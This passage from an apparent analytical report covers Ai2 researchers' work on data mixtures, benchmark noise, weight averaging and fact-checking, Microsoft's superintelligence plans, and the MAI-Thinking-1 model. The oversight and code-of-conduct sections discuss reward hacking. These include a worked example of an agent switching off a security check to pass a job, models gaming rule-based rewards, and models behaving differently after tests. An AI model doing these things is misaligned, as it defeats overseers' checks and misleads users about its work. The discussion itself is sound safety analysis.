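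The team tested the idea on five successive changes, which took the mixture from 24 web topics to 64 sources. They added programming languages and scientific text, reformatted a collection of scientific PDFs, dropped another source and then split the PDFs into topics. The table shows the improvements in average bits per byte over a mixture that uses each source in proportion to its size.

| Method | Small runs | Improvement |
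|---|---|---|
| Search again after every change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Keep most old proportions | 272 | 12.0% |
| Keep all old proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Keep the old small runs and refit | 268 | 11.4% |

The best mixture also reached the proportional mixture's final result in about a third of the training steps, 20,000 instead of 61,000.

The team proved, under the assumption that the formula holds, that reusing old proportions costs at most

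C · κ · ‖p̃ − q*‖,

where C is a constant, p̃ stands for the old proportions and q* for what they should be after the change. The factor κ is large when the old and new sources affect the same tests. For example, a new collection of code makes web pages about software less valuable, since both help with coding tests. Recalculating the share of that one web topic along with the code removed much of the loss. A person still has to notice such overlaps, because Olmix has no automatic way to find them.

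The 12% gain is easy to overrate because few teams would use every source strictly in proportion to its size, and the experiment did not include a mixture set by hand by an experienced person. The final models had only 1 billion parameters, and Chen's group wrote that tests at larger scales would increase confidence in the method.

The saving in compute also matters less to a large company. By the usual estimate, a small run takes 6 × 30 million parameters × 3 billion tokens, or 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. All 832 small runs together took about three quarters of the compute for one of the final 1-billion-parameter models, so reuse made a real difference at that scale. But they would add less than 0.1% to the compute for a run the size of Olmo 3 32B, so Microsoft could repeat the full search or use bigger models for it.

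According to the paper's credits, Mayee Chen, a Stanford student, led the work as an intern, with Lo and Soldaini as the main mentors. Jordan contributed to the method, and Hajishirzi gave research guidance. All but Chen are now at Microsoft, so Olmix is a useful comparison for Microsoft's own mixture search.

### Signal and noise in a test

Small experiments are useful for choosing training data only if their test scores are reliable. A 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 snapshots of one training run. A one-point difference between two data sources on that test may therefore be noise.

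Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Hajishirzi is an author, as are Lo and Noah Smith. A test's signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of comparable models, divided by their average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few snapshots, again divided by the average. The useful number is

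signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the signal was 0.056 and the noise 0.01, a ratio of 5.6. On MMLU, the 57-subject exam, the signal was almost the same, 0.054, but the noise was only 0.004, a ratio of 13.5. Both tests spread the models out about equally well, but a gap between two models' MMLU scores is much less likely to be an accident of when training stopped.

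To test whether this matters for real decisions, the team used models that Ai2 had trained on 25 different text collections at several sizes. They counted how often small models ranked a pair of collections in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. With 60-million-parameter models and scores in bits per byte, the rankings matched for 91.5% of pairs on MMLU and 65.8% on CommonsenseQA. Across tests, the ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in this rate, while signal or noise alone explained little.

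A team can measure noise from snapshots it has already saved, without training more models. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 extra models, varying either the starting weights or the order of the data, and found that tests with noisy scores across snapshots also had noisy scores across these models.

The most effective fix was to replace the usual score with bits per byte. The last two columns of the next table show how often results from a 150-million-parameter model correctly predicted which of two data collections was better for a 1-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right half the time. MBPP is a test of short Python programs, and PIQA tests practical knowledge of physical objects.

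| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Right choice, usual score | Right choice, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

A small model solves so few mathematics problems that choosing data by its score is no better than chance. The probability it assigns to the right answer becomes informative much earlier, and Olmix uses this measure for the same reason. But the measure doesn't always help. When the team used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's result on SQuAD, a reading test, using this probability raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

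Averaging the scores of the last few snapshots helped a little, as did dropping bad parts of a test. For example, the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios were a better guide than the whole exam. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Writing more questions can be a waste of effort by comparison, since 1,000 questions from an easier science test were a better guide to choices than all of MMLU.

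A test's usefulness also depends on the size of the model. On a 500-problem version of MATH, the ratio rose from 0.9 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 for models with 7 billion. On SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, it fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion to 2.0 at 32 billion because the larger models had nearly the same scores. At these sizes, the signal came from models made by different developers, so it reflects more than the developers' choice of data.

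A test with a high ratio may still measure the wrong thing. The older image-caption tests that SugarCrepe replaced could have separated models clearly and consistently while rewarding them for spotting bad grammar. A model may also assign a high probability to the reference answer without being able to produce it. Ai2's microanneals reduced this risk by testing data sources on a finished 7-billion-parameter model, which can already solve some problems.

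### Averaging and adding weights

After training several models, a team usually keeps the best one and discards the others. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the models' weights instead. The method requires models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, from the same pretrained weights with different settings. Farhadi is one of the 11 authors, but not one of the senior authors listed last.

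Take a model with only two weights, and two fine-tuned versions of it:

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned version A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuned version B | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Average of A and B | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The average is a single model, so running it takes no more compute than running A or B alone. The usual alternative, an ensemble, runs all the models and combines their answers, so an ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute.

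Wortsman's group fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP on ImageNet. Averaging all of them could do harm if one was bad, so the group sorted them by accuracy on held-out images and added each one to the average only if accuracy did not fall. The second column of results gives average accuracy on five collections of unfamiliar images, such as sketches.

| Method | ImageNet | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
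| Best single model | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Average of all 72 | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Average of the 5 selected | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.2 | 50.8 |

With a much larger image model, selective averaging reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%. In tests on text, it mostly added less than a point. Wortsman and colleagues also found that averaging, unlike an ensemble, did not bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

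This method did work for large language models. Ai2 used it on Olmo 3 32B, although the gain required a second mid-training run.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used the same idea to combine different skills. Hajishirzi and Farhadi are the last two authors, and Marco Tulio Ribeiro was at Microsoft Research. A task vector is what fine-tuning changed:

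τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start).

In the example with two weights, A's task vector is (0.4, −0.2) and B's is (0.2, 0.6). If A had learned to read traffic signs and B to recognise cars, adding both vectors to the starting point would give a model with weights (1.6, 2.4), which should do both. Subtracting A's vector from the starting point gives (0.6, 2.2), which should be worse at traffic signs. A scaling factor λ sets how far the weights move. With λ = 0.5, adding the two vectors gives (1.3, 2.2), the same as averaging the weights of A and B.

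In tests of CLIP on eight image tasks, a model made by adding two vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. A model made by adding all eight vectors kept 91.2%. Subtracting the vector for an unwanted task from the largest CLIP model lowered its accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over the eight tasks, while its ImageNet score fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

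*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) later concluded that this is possible only if different directions in the weights control different tasks, so that changing one task doesn't affect the others. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic* (2026). But *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says it has not yet reached its full potential, since a combined model should ideally match the specialised ones. For a company that can afford to train on all the tasks together, adding vectors seems most useful as a quick experiment.

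### Checking a text claim by claim

Most benchmarks have short answers that a program can mark right or wrong, but a page of text usually mixes true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), with Hajishirzi as last author, reports that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed the two. The Krishna on this paper is Kalpesh Krishna, not Ranjay.

FActScore splits a text into short statements with one piece of information each and checks every statement against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The score is

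f(y) = (number of supported statements in y) / (number of statements in y).

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes" contains three statements: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, and she won three Nobel Prizes. The first two are true, but the third is false because she won two prizes, so the score is 2/3, or 67%.

Three systems each wrote biographies of 183 people, and human reviewers checked them for mistakes. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, an older OpenAI model scored 42.5%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more mistakes towards the end of a text, which a test with short answers would not show.

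Human checking cost $4 per biography. Min and colleagues built an automatic checker whose scores came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. They used it on 6,500 texts from 13 models, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

The score measures how much of a text is supported, not how much the text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less or refusing to answer. ChatGPT refused 14% of the requests. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumption that every statement matters equally. A wrong middle name counts as much as a false criminal conviction. An unsupported statement may also be true. In a sample of 30 statements from Perplexity's biographies that annotators had marked as unsupported, three labels were the annotators' mistakes and one resulted from an error in Wikipedia.

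### Tracing an answer to its training text

Another way to check an answer is to look for its wording in the model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for Ai2's models. Hajishirzi and Farhadi are authors, along with Soldaini, Groeneveld and Lebrecht.

The tool depends on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list where the phrase could be, which takes only about 40 halvings for a trillion positions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool starts at each word of the answer and finds the longest passage from there that also occurs in the training text. It then drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

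In that survey's example, a model writes a short biography of Celine Dion. The phrases that match its training data include "Born on March 30, 1968, in", which states a specific fact, and "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from thousands of biographies. The survey describes such matches as a way to identify what a model has memorised, but that claim is too strong for common phrases. Even a rare match shows only that the text was in the training data, not that it caused the answer.

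Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share.

Only someone with the training data can build this kind of index. Microsoft could build one for its own models and use it internally to find out where a false claim came from or whether a model was copying private code. Outsiders would benefit only if Microsoft let them search it too.

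### Safety and oversight in the three records

Some of the safety work in these records concerns training data. Gadre and colleagues removed unsafe images and text from DataComp's pool and blurred people's faces. They still found demographic biases in how the trained models classified faces, and some of the outside datasets they tried could increase the risk of misclassification.

Task arithmetic offers a way to remove bad behaviour after training. Ilharco's group first trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The original model's share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Training it on polite comments instead reduced the share only to 1.8%. However, a separate program judged which outputs were toxic,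 and GPT-2 is far simpler than current models. The method also requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it offers little against a fault that nobody has noticed.

Tülu 3 treated safety mainly as refusing the right requests. The stages after supervised training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score while its overall average rose. The team released the model anyway, which suggests that they saw safety as one goal among several rather than a condition for release.

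The measurement work is more relevant to oversight, meaning people's ability to find out what a model is doing and correct it. RewardBench includes safety questions for the models that judge answers, and the IFBench experiments showed a model earning rewards while ignoring the user's question. FActScore finds false claims, and OLMoTrace helps explain some of them. These tools all look for errors in ordinary use and were not designed to detect a model that behaves well during a test and differently afterwards.

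Deception, sabotage and evasion of monitoring are not main subjects of the papers on OLMo, Tülu and Molmo. The three researchers have published hundreds of papers, which may include more safety work, but they are not known for it. Their models were also too weak at the time for some of these dangers to be pressing, but that reason no longer holds for the larger models they are working on at Microsoft.

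Ai2's openness may have done more for oversight than any single method. Outsiders could search the training data for leaked test questions, repeat part of a training run, or study how a fault developed from one snapshot of a model to the next. They could do this because Ai2 had a policy of releasing everything, which the researchers could not take with them when they left.

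## What Microsoft and the researchers have said they are building

Microsoft has described its plans for the Superintelligence team in an essay, a keynote, a draft rulebook and many interviews. Everyone who spoke had an interest. Mustafa Suleyman has to justify heavy spending and attract staff, Farhadi speaks as a Microsoft executive, and John Langford criticised the company after leaving it. Their statements are most useful where they are specific or where people with opposed interests agree.

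### Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence"

Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. Suleyman said when he announced the team in November 2025 that it would work towards "humanist superintelligence", very advanced AI that would "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally", as Goldman and Kahn reported. His essay, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, names medicine, energy and AI companions as fields for it. The companions would be cheap and available to everyone who wanted one, and would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. The essay also mentions Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's hope that global economic growth could rise to 10%, a rate at which the world's output would double about every seven years.

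Suleyman defines the AI by whom it serves, which gives little idea of how Microsoft would train it. The three researchers are not known for work on medicine or energy, so Microsoft presumably wanted them for its general models. Goldman and Kahn said that, for now, the superintelligence label was "better marketing than science". Meta had already adopted the label, and Suleyman was recruiting from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had a reason to use it too.

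Extracts appeared on the forum LessWrong under the title *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. A critic there objected to Suleyman's wish for humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain", fearing that developers would come to treat AI models the way factory farms treat animals.

Suleyman was more cautious about timing. He said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that it would take "a good year or two" for the team to produce frontier models, those among the most capable of their day. He also told Goldman and Kahn that the industry should go as fast as it could without causing harm. He promised a month later, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us". The promise doesn't specify who would decide that a system had such potential, or on what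 evidence.

### Reasons for the hires

The week before news of the hires broke in March 2026, Microsoft split its work on Copilot, its AI assistant, into four parts, including AI models. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence* linked the hires to this split, reporting that Suleyman could concentrate on in-house models with others looking after Copilot, and that Farhadi would work under him as a corporate vice president. Particle.news' *Microsoft Hires Ai2’s Ali Farhadi and UW Researchers for Suleyman’s Superintelligence Team* described the hires as part of an effort to rely less on OpenAI.

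In an interview that June, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman said that since the new OpenAI contract of October 2025 he had been assembling the team and building computer clusters large enough to train frontier models. This explains why he wanted people who had trained large models. The most likely reason he chose these researchers is that the OLMo group had carried out whole training runs together, which few intact teams outside the big companies had done.

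### Intelligence as a function of compute

Suleyman gave his most technical account of the plan on 2 June, in a keynote to software developers, which Microsoft published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). He said the computing power used to train frontier models had grown a trillionfold in 15 years and would grow another thousandfold in the next few. "Intelligence is now a function of compute," he said, and "log linear hill-climbing has become the norm".

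A log-linear relationship has the form

score = a + b · log₁₀ C,

where C is the amount of compute and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. If b were 5, a thousandfold increase would add 15 points. A trillionfold increase in 15 years means a tenfold increase every 15 months, so the next thousandfold would take a little under four years at the same pace. Suleyman did not say which score follows this line or how steep it is. No test with a maximum of 100 can follow it for ever.

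Microsoft sells computing power through its cloud business and can pay for more of it than most rivals, so Suleyman had a commercial reason to present compute as decisive. The claim also supports spending on larger clusters and on Maia 200, a chip that Microsoft designs together with its models. Suleyman said that running the MAI models on Maia 200 gave a further 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt.

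Hill climbing is a simple search method: make a small change, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*, published with the new models, applies the term to a whole organisation that keeps improving as it adds compute and better data. The term would also suit Ai2's microanneals, the small training runs that tested one data source at a time. With either approach, a team can steadily improve a score that measures the wrong thing.

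The same post rules out distillation from other laboratories and the use of unlicensed data, and gives self-sufficiency as the aim for Microsoft and its partners. In eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman placed the work on self-sufficiency in the previous six months, though in November he had said it was a year old. The later date is close to that of the new contract, so he may have meant the period in which Microsoft could train models of any size.

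Suleyman's emphasis had changed a little since November. Humanist superintelligence would now serve "people and organizations", and medicine was the only one of the essay's three fields that came up in the keynote. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, would jointly build a health model that the clinic would own.

Microsoft has kept working on medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, in which its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials.

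### Models tuned to one customer

Much of the keynote was about Frontier Tuning, a service that adapts MAI models to a customer's work. It relies on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. For example, a model might create a sales forecast in Excel and receive a reward if the spreadsheet passes a check. This method extends the verifiable rewards of Tülu 3 from single answers to longer jobs.

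Suleyman said that a model tuned for Excel was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and up to 10 times more efficient, and that another, tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey, beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost. According to a footnote to the transcript, the tenfold figures are projections. Microsoft compared OpenAI's public prices with its own prices, adjusted for the size of the model. Prices include the seller's profit, so the comparison shows what a customer might save but doesn't measure the models' efficiency.

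On joining Microsoft, Farhadi wrote on LinkedIn that it had "all the pieces to win in this AI race", including data, search, infrastructure and large corporate customers. Suleyman's November essay had rejected talk of a race. In August, Farhadi made the case for tuning at more length in an interview with GeekWire. He argued that companies would compete more on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment at scale than on building ever larger models. He thought that for much business work, a narrower model could match or beat a large one at a fraction of the cost.

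GeekWire presented the interview as part of Microsoft's effort to depend less on OpenAI, but Farhadi talked more about customers' independence. He said a company's intellectual property includes "how you work" as well as its data. So a hospital that tunes a model on its own procedures would not want what the model learns to reach a competitor through a shared system. The Superintelligence team's priority was to build both general models and specialised ones for fields such as health, cybersecurity and coding.

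These remarks fit Farhadi's research better than they fit the Ai2 chairman's explanation that Farhadi left to work on the largest models. In his papers, from XNOR-Net to the SERA coding agents, Farhadi has mostly tried to get good results with less computing. The remarks and the chairman's explanation could both be accurate, since a team may need a very strong general model before it can make good small ones. But in August Microsoft was selling mid-sized models against larger rival models, and any executive in that position would have reason to say that size matters less than cost.

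Farhadi's comments on openness were less obviously promotional. He called himself "a big advocate of open source" and did not rule out an open release from Microsoft, but GeekWire saw no sign of one in the near term. Suleyman had announced in June that developers would be able to tune the weights of some MAI models through outside hosting companies, which is well short of a fully open release.

When asked about artificial general intelligence, Farhadi replied, "I don't understand what that means." The Superintelligence team's name is evidently a poor guide to what he thinks the team should build.

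### Who leads the work

In the August interview, GeekWire called Farhadi the head of the team, a post Suleyman held when it began. Suleyman was still at Microsoft. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), an interview published on 14 September, described him as chief executive of Microsoft AI and the executive who leads its model development. This is consistent with Farhadi running the team day to day and reporting to Suleyman. Karén Simonyan was the team's chief scientist at its launch.

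This is still the best account of who does what as of December 2026, though the descriptions it relies on are at least three months old, and the one of Simonyan is much older. It means Farhadi can set the team's priorities, but Suleyman can overrule him and probably has more say over how much compute the team gets.

### A code of conduct for future models

On 14 September Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which sets out rules for the behaviour of MAI models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. Models released in 2026 therefore can't show whether Microsoft follows it.

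The main principle is that people matter more than AI, as Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reported. The draft sets up a chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model should follow, together with limits on what it may do. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) lists three of the requirements:

- A model must never resist correction or shutdown.
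- It must communicate in ways that people can understand.
- It must regard any breach of the code as a failure.

Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that models may not hide their reasoning.

The rule about breaches matters most for agents. Suppose a coding agent can finish a job only by switching off a security check. A program that tests just the finished code would reward it, whereas under the draft the agent has failed. Microsoft could build this into reinforcement learning by giving a reward of 1 for an honest success and 0 for any breach that a checker catches. If breaking the rules finishes the job with probability s, and the checker catches a fraction q of breaches, the average reward for breaking them is

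s · (1 − q).

Honest attempts earn p on average, where p is their chance of success. Training therefore favours honesty only if p is larger than s(1 − q). With s = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the checker has to catch at least 45% of breaches. On a harder job, with p = 0.1, it has to catch 89%. The rule is therefore hardest to teach on difficult tasks, which are the ones customers most want agents to do. Penalising breaches would help. If a caught breach earned −1 instead of 0, the checker would have to catch only about 42% on the harder job.

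In IFBench experiments by Hajishirzi's group, a model collected rewards for obeying checkable rules while ignoring the user's question, so the group knows how such training can go wrong. The three researchers are not known for work on catching a model that deliberately hides a breach, which is a different problem.

Microsoft invited anyone to comment on the draft in a public consultation, announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Woollacott (2026) also reported the request for feedback in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Outsiders can object before the rules take effect, but Microsoft decides which objections to accept.

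Microsoft had been working on the document for five or six months, according to Reuters, so it can't have been only a response to that week's news. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the risks, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed slowing AI development, and OpenAI agents had recently attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Work on the document must have started at about the time the Ai2 group arrived, but that doesn't show that any of them took part.

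In his interview with Herrera, Suleyman called on laboratories to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety agreement that other companies were discussing. He also listed obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, starting with finding a neutral party and defining what it would do. Until someone overcomes these obstacles, the public depends largely on Microsoft to report whether its models follow the code.

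### Langford's objection

Langford's description of Microsoft AI's leadership as "aggressively not research" deserves attention because he knows the field well. He helped found Microsoft Research's New York laboratory and is the main developer of Vowpal Wabbit, a widely known machine learning program. In his November post, he also concedes that bigger models make better predictions and that a business can forecast the returns to scale far more easily than the returns to research.

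He objects to giving up one for the other. His colleagues in New York had worked on new training objectives, a better optimiser and the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a network that feeds some of its results back into itself. Langford cites experiments at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which suggest that a variant can match an ordinary model twice its size. If so, it might halve the cost of training and running a model, in an industry whose investments are approaching a trillion dollars.

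Suleyman's formula helps to show what they disagree about. A discovery that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling C, which adds b · log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3b. If b is 5, the discovery adds 1.5 points, while a thousandfold increase in compute adds 15. A company that can buy the compute may well prefer that surer gain. But the discovery would add to the gain from whatever compute the company buys, and ten such discoveries would add as much as the thousandfold increase.

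The evidence for this discovery is still limited. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), Langford's own paper tested models with 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They did about as well as ordinary models trained on 50% more text. By the usual estimate, training an ordinary model of that size on 400 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of the compute for Olmo 3 32B. Microsoft AI would have had to pay for a much larger test to find out whether the gain held at larger scale.

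Microsoft Research describes the move differently. According to its page on AI Frontiers, the lab Langford had helped to found, the lab has joined Microsoft AI and will continue its research on agents and models there. The page still listed Ece Kamar as the lab's director. Microsoft Research last updated it on 14 September, nearly eight weeks before Langford's post, so it describes the lab's plans and is not a reply to him. Both accounts may be accurate, because work on agents, such as the AutoGen and Fara projects named on the page, could have continued while the New York group's work on new model designs lost support.

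Leaders hostile to research might still hire three professors and many of their colleagues, because much of the Ai2 group was best at the data work that Langford put at the centre of such a company. By "research" Langford seems to mean new objectives, optimisers and network designs. Careful experiments on data mixtures are research too, and leaders who care mostly about scale would have good reason to want them.

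Farhadi's account of his job lends Langford some support. Farhadi told GeekWire that the team had a long list of things it thought it should do, but put most of them off to keep a "laser focus" on its main mission. A new kind of Transformer from another lab could easily be among the things it put off. Langford blamed the leaders who came from Inflection, Suleyman's former startup, and Farhadi is not one of them. But GeekWire had identified him as head of the Superintelligence team weeks before AI Frontiers moved, so he either agreed with the priorities Langford found there or had not changed them.

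Langford's phrase is too strong if taken literally. Microsoft AI published the medical study in *Science*, and a week earlier it had published an account of its pre-training (Microsoft AI, 2026). Langford had also spent only about two months in the division before he wrote, and he had lost his group. His narrower claim, that new model designs from outside the main effort had trouble getting considered, is easier to accept because he was describing his own attempts.

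### Promises that someone could check

Breaking some of its promises would harm Microsoft. Customers may choose MAI models because Suleyman said they contain no distilled outputs or unlicensed data, and Microsoft could face lawsuits if that is false. The Mayo Clinic could contradict Microsoft about their joint model. Suleyman's forecast of frontier models within a year or two could also prove wrong, though the period he gave runs until November 2027. It would be much harder to show from any model that Microsoft had abandoned humanist superintelligence.

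Suleyman and Langford had opposing interests, but both described an organisation that relies mainly on scale to improve its models. Their agreement is good evidence of Microsoft's priorities, although Farhadi emphasised cost and specialised models more. It is weaker evidence of the three researchers' influence, because Suleyman set the goal before they arrived and gave the keynote only about ten weeks after they did. Farhadi's August interview is the best direct evidence of what one of them wants to build, but he was speaking for the company, and Hajishirzi and Krishna may have other preferences.

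## What Microsoft's released models show

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, its first in-house reasoning model, on 2 June 2026, about ten weeks after GeekWire reported that Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna were joining. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes the network, data and training in enough detail to compare them with the three researchers' work. A similar method doesn't prove that the three brought it to Microsoft, which may have learned it from published papers instead.

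### A trillion parameters, mostly idle

MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 78 layers and 962 billion parameters, of which it uses 34.7 billion for any one token. Every second layer has 512 experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The layers in between have an ordinary feed-forward block that processes every token. The experts are spread across many chips. To reduce traffic between chips, the network shortens each token's list of numbers from 6,656 to 3,072 before sending it to the experts.

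Five of every six attention layers cover only the last 512 tokens, and the sixth covers all the preceding text. This reduces the computation needed for long texts, and the finished model can handle about 256,000 tokens at once.

Microsoft AI credits these parts of the design mainly to Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Nvidia. Ai2's OLMoE also sends each token to eight experts, but so do other developers' models, and the OLMoE paper is not in the technical report's bibliography. The design has no one-bit weights like those of XNOR-Net, and training used mostly 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The design also has no small models nested inside the large one, as in MatFormer.

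The starting weights also differ from those of OLMo 2, which come from a single random distribution. When Microsoft's team gave the attention layers random starting weights, those layers blended the tokens so much that the router could barely distinguish them. In one example, the busiest expert received about four times an even share of tokens. The team therefore made the attention layers contribute nothing at first, which cut the busiest expert's load to about 1.6 times an even share.

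### Thirty trillion tokens

Pre-training used 30 trillion tokens, about five times as many as Olmo 3 32B. More than half were computer code:

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Tokens used (trillions) | Share of training | Average uses of each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 54.6% | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 15.8% | 2.2 |
| Web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 14.9% | 0.55 |
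| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.4% | 5.3 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Olmo 3's pre-training text was 76% web pages. Microsoft could filter web pages much more strictly because it started with more of them. Its own crawler collected about 1.2 trillion pages. Content filters left 794 billion, and removing exact copies left 423 billion. After the team also removed near-copies, 73 billion English pages remained. A quality model then discarded the worst 70% of those, and further filters reduced the number to 4.6 billion. Ai2 had used the same kinds of steps on a smaller scale.

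Microsoft AI used no public training datasets, so it did not train on Ai2's collections, such as Dolma. It also chose not to pre-train on text written by language models, and it used a detector to remove websites full of such text. Olmo 3's mid-training data, by contrast, was largely synthetic. However, most of Microsoft's code came from public GitHub projects up to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. The filters that the team lists for generated code seem aimed at files produced by software tools rather than code written by chatbots, so MAI-Thinking-1 probably learned from some AI-written code.

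Other companies' models also helped prepare the data. One of Alibaba's Qwen models grouped similar documents, and another graded web pages about programming. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is OpenAI's. These tools did not write any of the training text, so using them is not distillation, but it does mean Microsoft was not completely self-sufficient.

### A ladder of small models

Microsoft's team decided most design questions by training a series of models of increasing size, which it calls a scaling ladder. The smallest has 365 million active parameters and the largest 35.6 billion. Within an experiment, each model trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter. The team then fits the results of the standard design with

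L = A · C⁻ᵅ + E,

where L is the loss, C is the cost of training, and A, α and E are constants. If a new design reaches a loss L′ at a cost of C′, its efficiency gain is

EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′,

where f⁻¹(L′) is what the standard design would have to spend to reach the same loss. Suppose the standard design follows L = 10/√C + 1, so that spending 100 units gives a loss of 2.0. A new design spends 100 units and reaches 1.9. The standard design would need (10/0.9)², or about 123 units, to match it, so the efficiency gain is 1.23. By repeating this at several sizes, the team can see whether the gain shrinks as models grow.

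The team can measure cost in arithmetic operations or in hours, and the choice matters. One experiment compared the final layout, which has experts in every second layer, with two layouts that have experts in every layer:

| Layout | Gain by operations | Gain by training time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in every second layer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, one of them shared by all tokens | 1.03 | 0.82 |

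The layout with a shared expert needs slightly fewer operations, but the team rejected it because it takes longer to train on real chips. The result differs from OLMoE's, where adding a shared expert made the model slightly worse. An ablation result from one mixture-of-experts model may not hold for another.

MatFormer had fitted a similar formula to models that differed in size by a factor of 11. The models in Microsoft's full ladder differ by a factor of almost 100, but the experiment on layouts used only those with up to 2.6 billion active parameters.

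### The mixture that won too early

To choose a data mixture, Microsoft AI combined nearly 40 private tests into one score. Code counts for 50%, science and mathematics for 17.5% each, general knowledge for 10% and other languages for 5%. Like the Olmix team, Microsoft's team measures the probability a model assigns to a correct text instead of counting right answers.

For an earlier generation of the model, the team compared two training mixtures, one that was about half code and one with much more science. Small models trained on the science mixture did better on a held-out science test, as the team expected. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through training and finished ahead on the science test too.

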